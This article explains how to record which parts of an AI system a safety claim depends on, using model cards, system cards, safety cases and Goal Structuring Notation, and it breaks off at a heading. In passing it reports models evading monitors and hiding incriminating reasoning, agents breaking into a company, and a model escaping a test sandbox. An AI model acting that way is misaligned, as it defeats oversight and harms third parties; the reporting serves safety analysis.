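# How to document which parts of an AI system a safety claim depends on

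## What a safety claim is, and how it can depend on a part of the system

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system, used in a stated way, will not cause more than a stated level of harm. Developers make such claims when they release a model, when they license it to a company that builds products on it, and when a regulator asks why they think the release is safe enough. The claim holds only while certain conditions are met, such as that an output filter is running or that the model is the version the developer tested. Developers' published documents contain many of these conditions, but usually mix them with facts that don't affect the claim, so an engineer about to change part of the system cannot easily tell whether the claim depends on that part.

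The wording of a safety claim determines some of the conditions it depends on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes an absolute claim, for example that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved business settings, from a marginal claim, that it is at least as safe as the previous version. The absolute claim no longer applies when someone uses the system outside those settings. The marginal claim depends partly on a different system, the previous version. If that version turns out to have done serious harm, the comparison may still be correct, but it no longer gives much reason to think the new system is safe.

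### An invented example and a working test

Take an invented assistant for chemistry students. Its developer claims that at most 0.5% of harmful requests receive a harmful answer. A harmful request here is one that seeks help in hurting people, such as a recipe for a toxic gas, and the percentage counts every such request that anyone sends to the service, including those that get no answer at all. Three parts of the system keep the figure down:

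- refusal training, which taught the model to decline such requests;
- an output filter, a separate program that reads each answer before the student sees it and withholds the harmful ones;
- an account check, which turns away anyone without a verified student account.

The developer also records the servers' cloud region and the model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values it contains, a rough measure of its size).

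Real systems are layered in a similar way. For cyber abuse, OpenAI's *path to astra* lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden) and offline detection of misuse. Each of these is a component, which means any part of the deployed system: the model's weights, the system prompt (instructions the operator places before every conversation), the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions), a filter, a monitor, an access rule, or a human procedure such as staff reading flagged conversations. A safeguard is a component whose purpose is to prevent or limit harm.

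A fact about the system, its surroundings or its tests is a dependency of a safety claim if the claim would lose some or all of its support if that fact were false. A fact that could change without affecting that support is a description.

For the chemistry assistant, "the output filter is running" is a dependency, because if it were false, the developer would lose part of its reason for believing the 0.5% figure. The figure might still be correct, since the refusal training could be good enough alone, but the test concerns only the support for the claim. "The servers stand in Ireland" is a description, because the reasoning would be unaffected if it were false. A clerical error in the parameter count would not affect the reasoning either. If the count is wrong because someone swapped in another model, the swap matters a great deal, so the list of dependencies should include the statement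 that identifies the model version.

Whether a safety claim depends on a part of the system has to be decided separately for each claim. Every large language model, for example, has a knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data end. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives theirs as June 2026, in a one-line paragraph that isn't tied to any claim. For the claim that at most 0.5% of harmful requests receive a harmful answer, the cut-off is only a description, because a model that knows nothing of this summer's news declines a request for a toxic gas just as well. But if the developer also claims that the assistant will rarely give students out-of-date handling instructions for hazardous substances, the support for that claim would weaken if the true cut-off were three years earlier than the recorded one. The cut-off could also matter to the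 0.5% claim if the testers had taken their harmful requests from a published collection. The model might then have seen the requests in training, so whether the collection appeared before or after the cut-off would affect how strongly the test result supports the claim.

A safety claim can also depend on something outside the system. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a safety component that uses an infrared camera to detect whether a worker is standing in a danger zone. Its output is reliable only if the camera can detect the worker's body heat through their clothing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. A list of the camera's parts would not include this dependency. A dependency can be indirect, as in an example from KANBrief's *Safety in AI systems* (2022), where a product is safe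 if its electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. A dependency that the developer relies on without offering evidence is an assumption.

### Three ways of depending

In the simplest case, a component is what makes the system safe. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Mythos, with looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still judges the catastrophic risk in this category to be low, though not negligible, because of its protections, which include real-time classifiers, access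 controls and security against theft of the weights. Without these protections, that judgement would have no basis, because the weights would be just as capable. The commentator Mowshowitz reports the same arrangement for the successor models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so a safety claim that names only "the model" cannot be precise about either release.

A safety argument can also use a premise about a component that nobody built for safety. Anthropic has a higher threshold, CB-2, for a model that could replace the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop a novel weapon. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls below this threshold because of the model's weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The conclusion depends on these weaknesses, even though they are not safeguards and the company would presumably like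 to train most of them away. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, it revisited the same premise, and its *System Card* (2026) for that model records no improvement on several of the weaknesses. A developer that listed only its safeguards as dependencies would have had no reminder to check whether the weaknesses remained.

Finally, a safety claim may depend on a component because testers gathered the evidence with it in place. Much of what Anthropic knows about those weaknesses comes from experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They generally used an earlier snapshot that lacked the usual training to refuse, along with extended thinking, web search and research tools. The result therefore depends on that snapshot and those aids. With better tools, the experts might have got further. Anthropic concedes that the weaknesses, though present in the final model,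 may have been more pronounced in the snapshot. That bears directly on the CB-2 judgement, although Anthropic also ran automated tests for the threshold on the final model.

Another part of the same document shows how far a test condition can move a result. Anthropic put harmful requests to Fable 5.1 in seven languages and 16 policy areas, and counted the responses that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, with its system prompt. The model therefore gave harmful help in about 5.3% of cases without the prompt and 0.47% with it. A claim of "at most 0.5%" would be wrong by a factor of about ten without the prompt and, given the stated margin of 0.08 percentage points, not quite certain with it. The system prompt is both a protection and a condition of the test. Because Anthropic tested a near-final version of the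 prompt, the 99.53% figure applies to the final version only if the last edits did not make it less protective.

Testers can keep a safety claim from depending on a component by running the test without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests, in which attackers craft prompts to get round the model's refusals. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, and the card warns that the section "only measures one layer of robustness". Those scores stay valid if a production classifier fails. The scores for users under 18 do depend on the protections for minors, because OpenAI measured them with those protections switched on.

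How a claim depends on a component matters because the remedy differs. If a safeguard fails, someone has to restore or replace it. If a premise about the model stops being true, the argument needs rethinking, and repairing the software won't help. If the harness changes, the tests need to be rerun, though the results may well be the same. A claim about the chemistry assistant could depend on its output filter in all three ways: the filter withholds harmful answers, the developer may argue from the premise that it reads the entire answer, and the testers may have had it running.

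Mistaking one kind of dependence for another can mislead a customer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contends that a safety argument Google DeepMind presented as being about what its model is unable to do was arguably about control, because it relied on assumptions about oversight. A genuine inability remains with the model wherever it is used, but a customer who buys access to the model does not receive the oversight that the company set up.

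### Model cards, system cards and safety cases

A model card is a short standard document on a model's details, intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format, with nine sections over one to two pages. Its main aim was to show how performance varies between groups of people, after researchers had found that some face-recognition systems worked badly for darker-skinned women. The template doesn't separate information that a claim depends on from information that only describes the model. For example, the licence and a contact address go in one section, and a warning such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are the fragments into which a model splits text) goes in the next. Only the warning limits what a user may conclude from the test results, but nothing in the template marks this.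 *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) still treats the proposal as the baseline for current practice. It reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

A system card is the longer report on tests and safeguards that AI developers publish with a model. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and notes which of the two configurations each evaluation used, so it is already a partial record of test conditions. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends making the model card a subsection of the system card or a linked document. Developers don't all use the same names for these documents. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 14 pages in Google's model card for that model and 217 in a separate safety and security report, which covers much of what other developers put in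 a system card.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It is the safety variety of what engineers call an assurance case, and it often comes with a diagram in a special notation. British nuclear regulation introduced it formally in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their own safety policies. What sets it apart from the two kinds of card is the obligation to explain why the information adds up to safety. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four elements:

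| Element | What it contains | For the chemistry assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument is valid | Verified students, this model version, filter and account check running |
| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | At most 0.5% of harmful requests receive a harmful answer |
| Arguments | Why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives | How refusal training, filter and account check together keep harmful answers rare |
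| Evidence | Observable facts that support the argument | Results of tests with harmful requests |

The scope of a safety case is the natural place to record dependencies. Buhl and colleagues propose that it specify the system and its deployment, list which changes the existing case covers and which require an updated one, and state any time limit, excluded use or assumption, such as that a safeguard resists jailbreaks. But a scope can still mix dependencies with descriptions. In their illustrative sketch, the system specification lists both a count of one trillion parameters and an AI assistant that flags suspicious activity to staff. The sketched argument is that the system lacks the capability to cause serious harm even if it tries. By the working test, the monitor is a description for that argument, because switching it off would leave the reasoning intact. The same monitor would be a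 dependency for an argument that the developer can catch misuse in time.

Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, also object that most safety cases for advanced AI justify a finished product at release, whereas in other industries the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. If they are right, decisions made during training, such as which texts to filter out of the data, should count as possible dependencies, just like the filters that run in the finished product.

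### Four views and two questions

Some people think documentation should describe the whole system, since nobody can know in advance which facts will matter. Others think dependencies belong in a written safety argument, with each fact beside the step that needs it. Some engineers would rather calculate the dependencies from a model of the system, using its components' failure rates and the combinations of failures that allow harm. Others would have the developer write down beforehand what would invalidate the claim. They disagree about whether any part of an AI system can safely be left off the list of dependencies, and about whether people act on a recorded dependency when the system changes.

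## The view that documentation should describe the whole system

One argument for broad documentation is that different readers need different information. Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to be used by developers deciding how to train their next model, buyers choosing between models, and regulators working out what to ask about a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for datasets, the collections of text, images or other material that developers use to train and test models. The idea came from the electronics industry, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A resistor manufacturer doesn't know whether a buyer will put its resistors in a toaster or a heart monitor, so it prints every line of the sheet because it can't tell which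 one someone's safety will depend on.

A datasheet for a dataset covers why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what they recommend using it for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions, including who funded the dataset, whether it is complete or only a sample, and whether it identifies groups of people by gender or race. The paper adapts the format for security and concludes that only a few extra questions are needed, because the existing ones already cover some of what a security specialist would want to know. This is modest evidence for broad documentation, since questions written for one set of readers turned out to be useful to another. However, the conclusion is a judgement about the template and isn't based on records of attacks that a datasheet helped to stop.

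An author also can't foresee every claim people will make later, or every doubt they will raise about an old one. Suppose the developer of the chemistry assistant learns, a year after release, that the harmful requests in its test had been on a public website for some time. A list of the websites in the training data would help determine whether the model had been trained on those requests. But nobody had a reason to call that list a dependency before the discovery, so a developer who recorded only known dependencies would probably not have kept it.

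Standard fields also let a buyer compare two model cards. People seem to take some notice of the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 of them, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, though people can download a model without checking its safety. In practice, leading developers' documents are hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* compared the documentation for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and found major differences in scope, depth and structure. For example, xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta gave much of its space to environmental footprint and fine-tuning. Even cards from one company may not be comparable. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns against directly comparing its latest results with scores that appear only in earlier cards, because its policies, graders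 and datasets change over time.

### The nine fields of a model card

A model card has nine fields, and readers can decide whether an entry in one of them is a dependency only once they have a claim. The table applies the working test to the claim that the chemistry assistant gives a harmful answer to at most 0.5% of harmful requests. The entries are invented.

| Field | Possible entry | For the 0.5% claim |
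|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, release date, licence, contact address | The version is a dependency; the rest is description |
| Intended use | Coursework questions from verified students | Dependency |
| Factors | Language of the request, branch of chemistry | Dependency if the rate of harmful answers varies with them |
| Metrics | Share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, as judged by two chemists | Dependency |
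| Evaluation data | 4,000 harmful requests, written for the test | Dependency |
| Training data | Textbooks, journals, public web pages | Usually description |
| Quantitative analyses | Rate of harmful answers for each language | Dependency, since these results are the evidence |
| Ethical considerations | Use of students' data, foreseen risks and remedies | Mostly description, except for remedies that the argument uses |
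| Caveats and recommendations | "Not tested with uploaded images" | Dependency if students can upload images |

Even a single field can contain both details that a safety claim depends on and details that only describe the system. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) summarises the first field as covering the release date, version, type of model, licence, responsible parties and contact details. The test results may not apply to a new version, but changing the contact address doesn't affect the claim.

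Factors are the groups of people, the equipment and the surroundings across which a model's performance may vary. For the assistant, the most important factor is probably language. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer to 0.3% of harmful requests in English and to 3% of those in other languages. If 5% of the harmful requests are in other languages, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.435%, and the claim is correct. If that share rises to 10%, the rate is 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.57%, and the claim is false, although the system has not changed. A developer who thought only about components would have missed this, but the factors field at least prompts developers to consider whether performance varies by language.

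The training data field usually only describes the system, because the developer tests what the model does rather than what it was trained on. But if the developer argues that the model can't give a recipe for a toxic gas because its training data contained no such recipe, the argument depends mainly on the contents of that field. A safety claim can also depend on how much the training and test requests overlap.

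### The Model Documentation Form

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, has a Model Documentation Form in its Transparency Chapter. The form covers much of the same ground as a model card, with more detail on how the developer built the model. Its items sort in a similar way:

- The model's identity, the earlier models from which the developer built it, its intended uses and the kinds of system into which others may integrate it become dependencies of most safety claims. The form calls the second of these "model dependencies", which is a much narrower use of the word than the one here.
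- The sources of the training data, and the measures for detecting unsuitable or biased material, usually stay descriptions, with the same exceptions as before.
- The number of parameters, the training time, the amount of computation and the energy consumption are descriptions for nearly every claim about harmful answers.

The last group illustrates the argument about many readers. The amount of computation doesn't affect the 0.5% claim, but a regulator needs to know it because it determines whether a model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The form sorts facts by who needs them rather than by which conclusion they support, indicating which items are for the EU's AI Office, which for national authorities and which for companies that build on the model.

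Even if every field were filled in perfectly, the form would leave out much of what keeps the chemistry assistant safe, because it documents a model, and the output filter and account check are parts of the system around that model. Under the Code, safety tests and safeguards for the most capable models go in a separate Model Report.

### What system cards connect to a conclusion

System cards are supposed to fill that gap. In 2025, *Blueprints of Trust* criticized most system cards for still concentrating on the model and leaving out controls such as login checks, isolation, logging and rate limits. Some cards now describe such controls. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers encryption and access controls for saved copies of the model, and a monitoring system for internal use that can page staff to stop a task. OpenAI adopted stricter controls after its own agents broke into Hugging Face,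 a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and the card mentions the incident.

Mentioning a component is easier than connecting it to a conclusion. Anthropic makes this connection for biology in the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5.5, where it treats the model as able to help people make known weapons and therefore releases it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. An engineer who wanted to loosen those safeguards would find the reason not to in the same paragraph. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has chosen a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which it calls temporary, while it works to reduce how many harmless requests its classifiers block. That entry is particularly useful because Anthropic already expects to change the setting.

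Elsewhere, the summary connects results less clearly to the parts of the system tested. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 handled single harmful requests slightly less well than its predecessor, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. It doesn't state there whether a system prompt was in place, although the prompt had made a tenfold difference for Fable 5.1. Anthropic does state that it tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so a claim that the released product resists such misuse would depend heavily on those safeguards.

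The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a long descriptive passage near the start. In it, Anthropic says that its web crawler obeys website owners' instructions, that it works only with data platforms committed to fair pay, and that an Irish subsidiary provides its models in the European Economic Area. Website owners, data workers and regulators have reason to look these things up, but none of these details supports a conclusion about misuse. Directly after a note on how to contact support, Anthropic states that it tested the final snapshots of the models unless it specifies otherwise. Nearly every result in the document depends on that statement, but nothing in the layout marks it as more important than the sentences around it.

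OpenAI offers a good example of measuring what a component adds. It tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, with and without "safety context", a safeguard outside the model that gathers warning signs from several conversations. Readers can compare the results to judge how much a claim about such conversations depends on the safeguard.

OpenAI also regards the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developers intend, as the main protection against misaligned behaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer. But according to the card's overview, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors in adversarial tests, which weakens confidence in monitoring. So a claim that monitoring would catch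 sabotage depends on how candid the model is in its reasoning as well as on the monitor itself.

The later card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol is vaguer at an important point about which safeguards its safety claim depends on. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage in which OpenAI finds that both models reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet" and refers readers to other sections for the details. Readers can tell from this phrase that safeguards are in place, but an engineer couldn't check a planned change against it.

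Sometimes the component missing from the documentation is another model. When Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A claim about what Fable's users can obtain therefore depends on how those two models respond to the requests that Fable's safeguards block. A model card for Fable alone has no obvious place to describe those responses. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), does include one sentence that ties Fable's general release to its safeguards.

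### What audits of these documents have found

Broad documentation works only if developers fill in the fields, and they generally do so unevenly. The latest broad measurement is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual effort to score developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may come from changes in the companies and questions, so it does not necessarily mean that every developer became more secretive.

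The pattern of gaps is more informative than the average. Companies tended to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but they disclosed less about the methods behind the evaluations, the involvement of third parties, the information others would need to reproduce a result, and the overlap between training and test data. These omissions are especially serious for someone trying to identify what a safety claim depends on. A company might report a score of 0.4% harmful answers but omit the facts that determine how much the score supports the claim. *AI Transparency Atlas* also found gaps in safety-critical categories.

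Neither audit measures whether a document would help anyone decide if a change is safe. A high transparency score may even mislead on this point, since a company can earn credit for disclosing facts that none of its safety claims depend on. But the index does give a reason to doubt that developers will disclose everything voluntarily. The five members it scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, all ranked in the middle. The index attributes this to large companies wanting to avoid a very low rank but having little incentive to be highly transparent.

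Security is a better reason to omit some details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because information that lets outsiders hold a company to account can also help people who want to cause harm. For the chemistry assistant, publishing the phrases that trigger the output filter would show attackers which phrases to avoid. The developer can keep the full description internal and publish a shorter one, but outsiders then have to trust that the full version exists and is accurate.

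### Standards for reporting tests

One response to these gaps is to standardise how developers report tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues proposed a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with 28 criteria in six categories and worked examples of exemplary reporting. They did so because many reports didn't contain enough information for third parties to vouch for the quality of a test. The criteria cover the conditions behind a result, such as which version of the model the testers used and which safeguards were active. A safety claim that uses the result as evidence depends on these conditions.

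Developers already give such details to selected outsiders, including government AI safety institutes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from the spring of 2025 with the checklist and argues for publishing more of the details, so that a wider range of experts can suggest improvements to the methods. A related proposal from 2025, the audit card, would also report who ran the test, what access they had to the model, and whether they had conflicts of interest. Access matters because an auditor who saw only the finished product can't vouch for what the model would do without its filter.

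A test of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows why the conditions have to accompany the number. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files outside its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping from it. The figures therefore support a comparison between the models in that setting, but they provide very little evidence of how often an escape would happen in ordinary use. A reader who saw only the 3.1% could mistake it for an estimate of that rate.

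The second result comes from expert teams who tried to plan difficult biological and chemical work with the model's help. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which seems reassuring. But the teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic concedes may have come from particular products and tools rather than the model's capability. Any reassurance from the low scores therefore depends partly on software that the company may well improve. Readers couldn't have known this from a card that gave the scores but left out the faulty tools.

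STREAM is narrower than a model card, and this is probably its main advantage. The developer has to report what each test result is based on, and can do that without deciding which safety claim matters most or knowing who will use the result later. But the checklist covers only tests, so a report could meet all 28 criteria and still omit an account check that nobody tested, or an assumption about how many students write in Portuguese.

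### Whether a description can be ranked

The main objection to broad documentation is that an unranked list makes it hard to find the facts a safety claim depends on. If a developer records 300 facts about the chemistry assistant and the 0.5% claim depends on 12 of them, an engineer who wants to change the output filter has to work out which 12, usually under time pressure and without having taken part in the original tests. Adding more facts makes this harder. A long document can also look complete when it isn't, because readers don't notice a missing fact unless the document has an empty field for it.

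Readers of system cards already decide for themselves which parts to read. Mowshowitz, who reviews the cards regularly, writes that much of the GPT-6.2 card needs to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as one would expect, and that he tried to skip those parts. His remark reflects both sides of the dispute, since the dull parts have a purpose but an experienced reader still skips them. A less experienced reader wouldn't know which parts to skip.

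Defenders of broad documentation can reply that facts can only be ranked by their importance to a particular claim, and that whoever writes a card may not be making one. Someone who publishes a dataset doesn't know whether a hospital or a games company will use it. To rank the facts, they would have to guess what other people will argue, and a wrong guess could do harm because users would give less attention to the facts ranked lowest. A single ranking couldn't even serve both claims about the chemistry assistant, since the knowledge cut-off matters to one and hardly at all to the other.

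This reply is convincing for datasets and for models that strangers will adapt to their own purposes. It is much less convincing for the system cards of leading developers, since these companies do claim that a model falls below a threshold or that its safeguards are sufficient for release. They know which evidence they used for these claims, and they can mark it without deleting anything other readers need. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already does something like this. Under biology, it has separate headings for evaluations used to assess the High threshold, evaluations used to assess the Critical threshold, and "additional informational assessments".

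Anthropic keeps part of its ranking in a separate document. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and refers to the August *Risk Report* (2026) for the supporting argument, which has eight numbered claims. Someone who reads only the system card learns the conclusion and many relevant test results, but has to open the *Risk Report* to see how the results are meant to support the conclusion.

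A developer's conclusion can depend on more than the evidence marked as used to reach it. Suppose an "informational" test had shown GPT-6.2 Astra to be far better at planning biological attacks than the tests under the other two headings indicated. OpenAI would presumably have had to reconsider its conclusion. That conclusion therefore depends on the informational tests having shown no such result, even though a reader might infer from their heading that they can be safely ignored.

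## The view that dependencies belong in a written safety argument

A developer can make that kind of dependence visible by writing out its argument. OpenAI, for example, could list "no informational test showed a greater ability to plan attacks" as a premise, and readers would know that its conclusion depends on that result. The developer doesn't have to rank facts by their general importance. It puts each fact beside the step of reasoning that uses it and leaves out facts that no step uses.

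In 2011, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, criticised the common practice of including anything with "any possible bearing on the safety of the system". Arguments written that way tend to ramble and include material just in case, and they sometimes lack a necessary element because nobody notices the gap among so many pages. This criticism is based on familiarity with safety cases rather than a count of errors, but an official British inquiry had found many of the same problems two years earlier and criticised safety cases as paperwork.

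### The elements of Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. A volunteer working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains the standard, whose third version dates from May 2021. The main claim is at the top. Lines with solid arrowheads lead down from each claim to the claims or evidence that support it, and lines with hollow arrowheads lead sideways to information that helps the reader interpret it. The standard forbids loops, so no claim can support itself.

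GSN has six basic elements. The examples belong to the invented chemistry assistant.

| Element | What it holds | Example | Can it be true or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | "At most 0.5% of harmful requests receive a harmful answer" | Yes |
| Strategy | How the goals below support the goal above | "Argue from the model's refusals and the filter's success rate" | No, though the reasoning can be weak |
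| Solution | A reference to evidence | "Report on the test with 4,000 harmful requests" | No, though the report can be wrong or irrelevant |
| Context | Background information, or a reference to it | "Definition of the assistant" | Disputed |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "At most 7% of harmful requests are in languages other than English" | Yes |
| Justification | A reason for a claim's inclusion or wording, or for a strategy | "The company's testing policy allows this method" | Yes |

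Such a diagram helps when part of the system changes. Suppose the model alone gives a harmful answer to 4% of harmful requests, and the filter withholds 90% of those answers. The system then gives harmful answers to 0.4% of harmful requests, so the main claim is true. An engineer who wants to install a faster filter can start at the goal about the old filter's success rate and follow the lines up to the main claim. If the new filter withholds only 85% of the harmful answers, the figure rises to 0.6% and the claim is false. The servers' cloud region has no line leading from it because no step of the argument uses it.

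The assumption in the table matters as much as the filter, because the claim can be false if more than 7% of requests are in other languages. The developer has offered no evidence that the share stays at or below 7%, but readers can see from the diagram that the claim depends on this assumption.

Justifications are easier to overlook because they look like comments on the argument rather than parts of it. In an example from Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011), engineers assign each part of a control system a safety integrity level, which determines how rigorously they must develop it. A justification states that this assignment is "correct and complete". If that were false, the conclusion about the software would lose support, so the justification is a dependency by the working test. The standard acknowledges that a reader could reasonably question whether the levels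 suit the hazards.

Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the element the author attaches them to, but a justification applies only to its own element. Misunderstanding one piece of context near the top can therefore affect every step below it.

### Three readings of a context element

The 2011 standard contains a diagram whose main goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. Beside the goal is a context element with the words "Control System Definition". Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, pointed out that a reader could take these words in three ways:

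- The system, as people actually operate it, matches the document. This is a claim, and somebody must check it, because a false premise undermines the conclusion.
- The document identifies the system that the argument is about. This only fixes a meaning, so it can't be true or false.
- The document is there for anyone who wants details. The effect on the argument is then impossible to determine, because a reader could look up anything in it.

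The same problem would arise if the developer of the chemistry assistant attached to its main claim a 40-page specification that included the model version, filter settings and parameter count. On the first reading, the developer asserts that all of these match the running service. On the second, it only identifies the assistant. On the third, readers can't tell whether the argument uses the filter settings.

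Graydon looked for an answer in the two most authoritative descriptions of GSN, the 2011 standard and Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis. The standard states that context should not hold information intended to support the validity of a claim. It gives two examples. An author who claims a failure rate below one in a million per year should not attach a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures could combine to cause an accident) as context, because it is evidence and belongs in a solution. The statement "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once, should not appear as context either, because it is an assumption. Graydon concluded that this rule excludes the first reading.

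The other two readings remain possible. One of Kelly's context elements defines "sufficient" as meeting a target failure rate of one in a million per flight hour, which fits the second. Another, in the control system diagram, is called "Operating Role and Context", but the goal beside it doesn't mention an operating role, so it fits the third reading better. A further example from Kelly fits neither, because it attaches a list of component failure modes to a fault tree, apparently to show where the tree's contents came from.

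The 2011 standard supports the first reading more than Graydon's analysis suggests. Graydon quotes the second half of one of the standard's sentences but omits the first half, "a contextual statement makes an assertion in the argument structure". If context makes an assertion, that assertion can presumably be false. SCSC kept the omitted remark in the 2021 version.

### Two reviewers and an unchecked list

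Graydon describes how a disagreement about notation could cause reviewers to miss a hazard. Several people review a large argument, each taking a part. Reviewer A finds a hazard list attached as context, reads it as an explanation of the term "hazard list", and sees nothing to check. Reviewer B, who has a lower part of the argument, reads the same element as a claim that this is the right list and that it contains everything the argument needs. B assumes that whoever reviewed the upper part has checked this claim. Neither reviewer has checked it, and the system may go into service with a significant hazard unaddressed.

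In a second example, a reviewer reads a description of the operating context as a limit on where the argument applies. Someone else finds a statement in that description about how people will use the system and assumes the review confirmed it. Both examples are hypothetical, and Graydon doesn't cite a real review that failed this way. But they are plausible, especially for AI systems, where one company may write the argument about a model and another the argument about the product.

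For the chemistry assistant, the risky context element might be "Users: verified students". One reviewer reads it as limiting the safety claim to students. Another, who is reviewing the filter tests, reads it as an established fact and accepts a test without skilled attackers because students are unlikely to be skilled attackers. Nobody asks whether students lend their accounts to other people.

### Context as a definition

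Graydon's remedy is to restrict context to definitions. Every context element must have the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its explication, which states what the phrase means. An explication can be clear or unclear, but not true or false. The reader should understand the argument as if Y replaced X wherever the element applies.

An author may not give one phrase two meanings in the same place, or define a phrase in terms of itself. Authors should set defined phrases apart from the surrounding text, for example with italics, so that readers don't assume the everyday meaning. They should also avoid phrases whose everyday meaning would mislead. If "verified student" meant anyone with a university email address, the claim that only verified students can use the assistant would sound stronger than it is. A reader who replaced the phrase with its definition would notice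 that professors can also use the assistant, as can people who graduated decades ago from some universities.

Substitution also helps to expose a premise hidden in a definition. Suppose the developer writes "Output filter: the program in document F, which reads every answer in full before the student sees it". Substituting this definition into the goal "the output filter withholds 90% of harmful answers" adds the claim that the program reads every answer in full, which could be false, for instance if the assistant displays its answers word by word. The developer should define the filter only as the program in document F, and make "the filter reads every answer in full" a separate goal with its own evidence.

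A pure definition is neither a dependency nor a description under the working test. It can't be false, so it can't weaken the claim that way, but changing it changes the claim. If the developer stopped counting requests for recreational drugs as harmful, the sentence "at most 0.5% of harmful requests receive a harmful answer" would read the same, but the earlier test results would be evidence for a different claim. A record of dependencies therefore also needs the definitions and their versions.

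Graydon checked whether authors could still do everything they had used context for, and found six uses. He keeps only one, explaining a term. Authors who want to link to a document must give the link a purpose, such as defining a phrase or citing evidence. They must also state premises as premises, and he sees no clear use for general background information that is neither a premise nor a definition. The circumstances in which someone wrote the argument matter only where they affect the meaning of a phrase, and he notes that most are irrelevant. The sixth use, keeping the text short, suffers most. One hazard log may serve as a list of hazards, a source on their severity and a sign of a project's progress, and the author may now have to write a separate element for each role. Graydon accepts the extra writing for the sake of clarity.

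### The insulin pump

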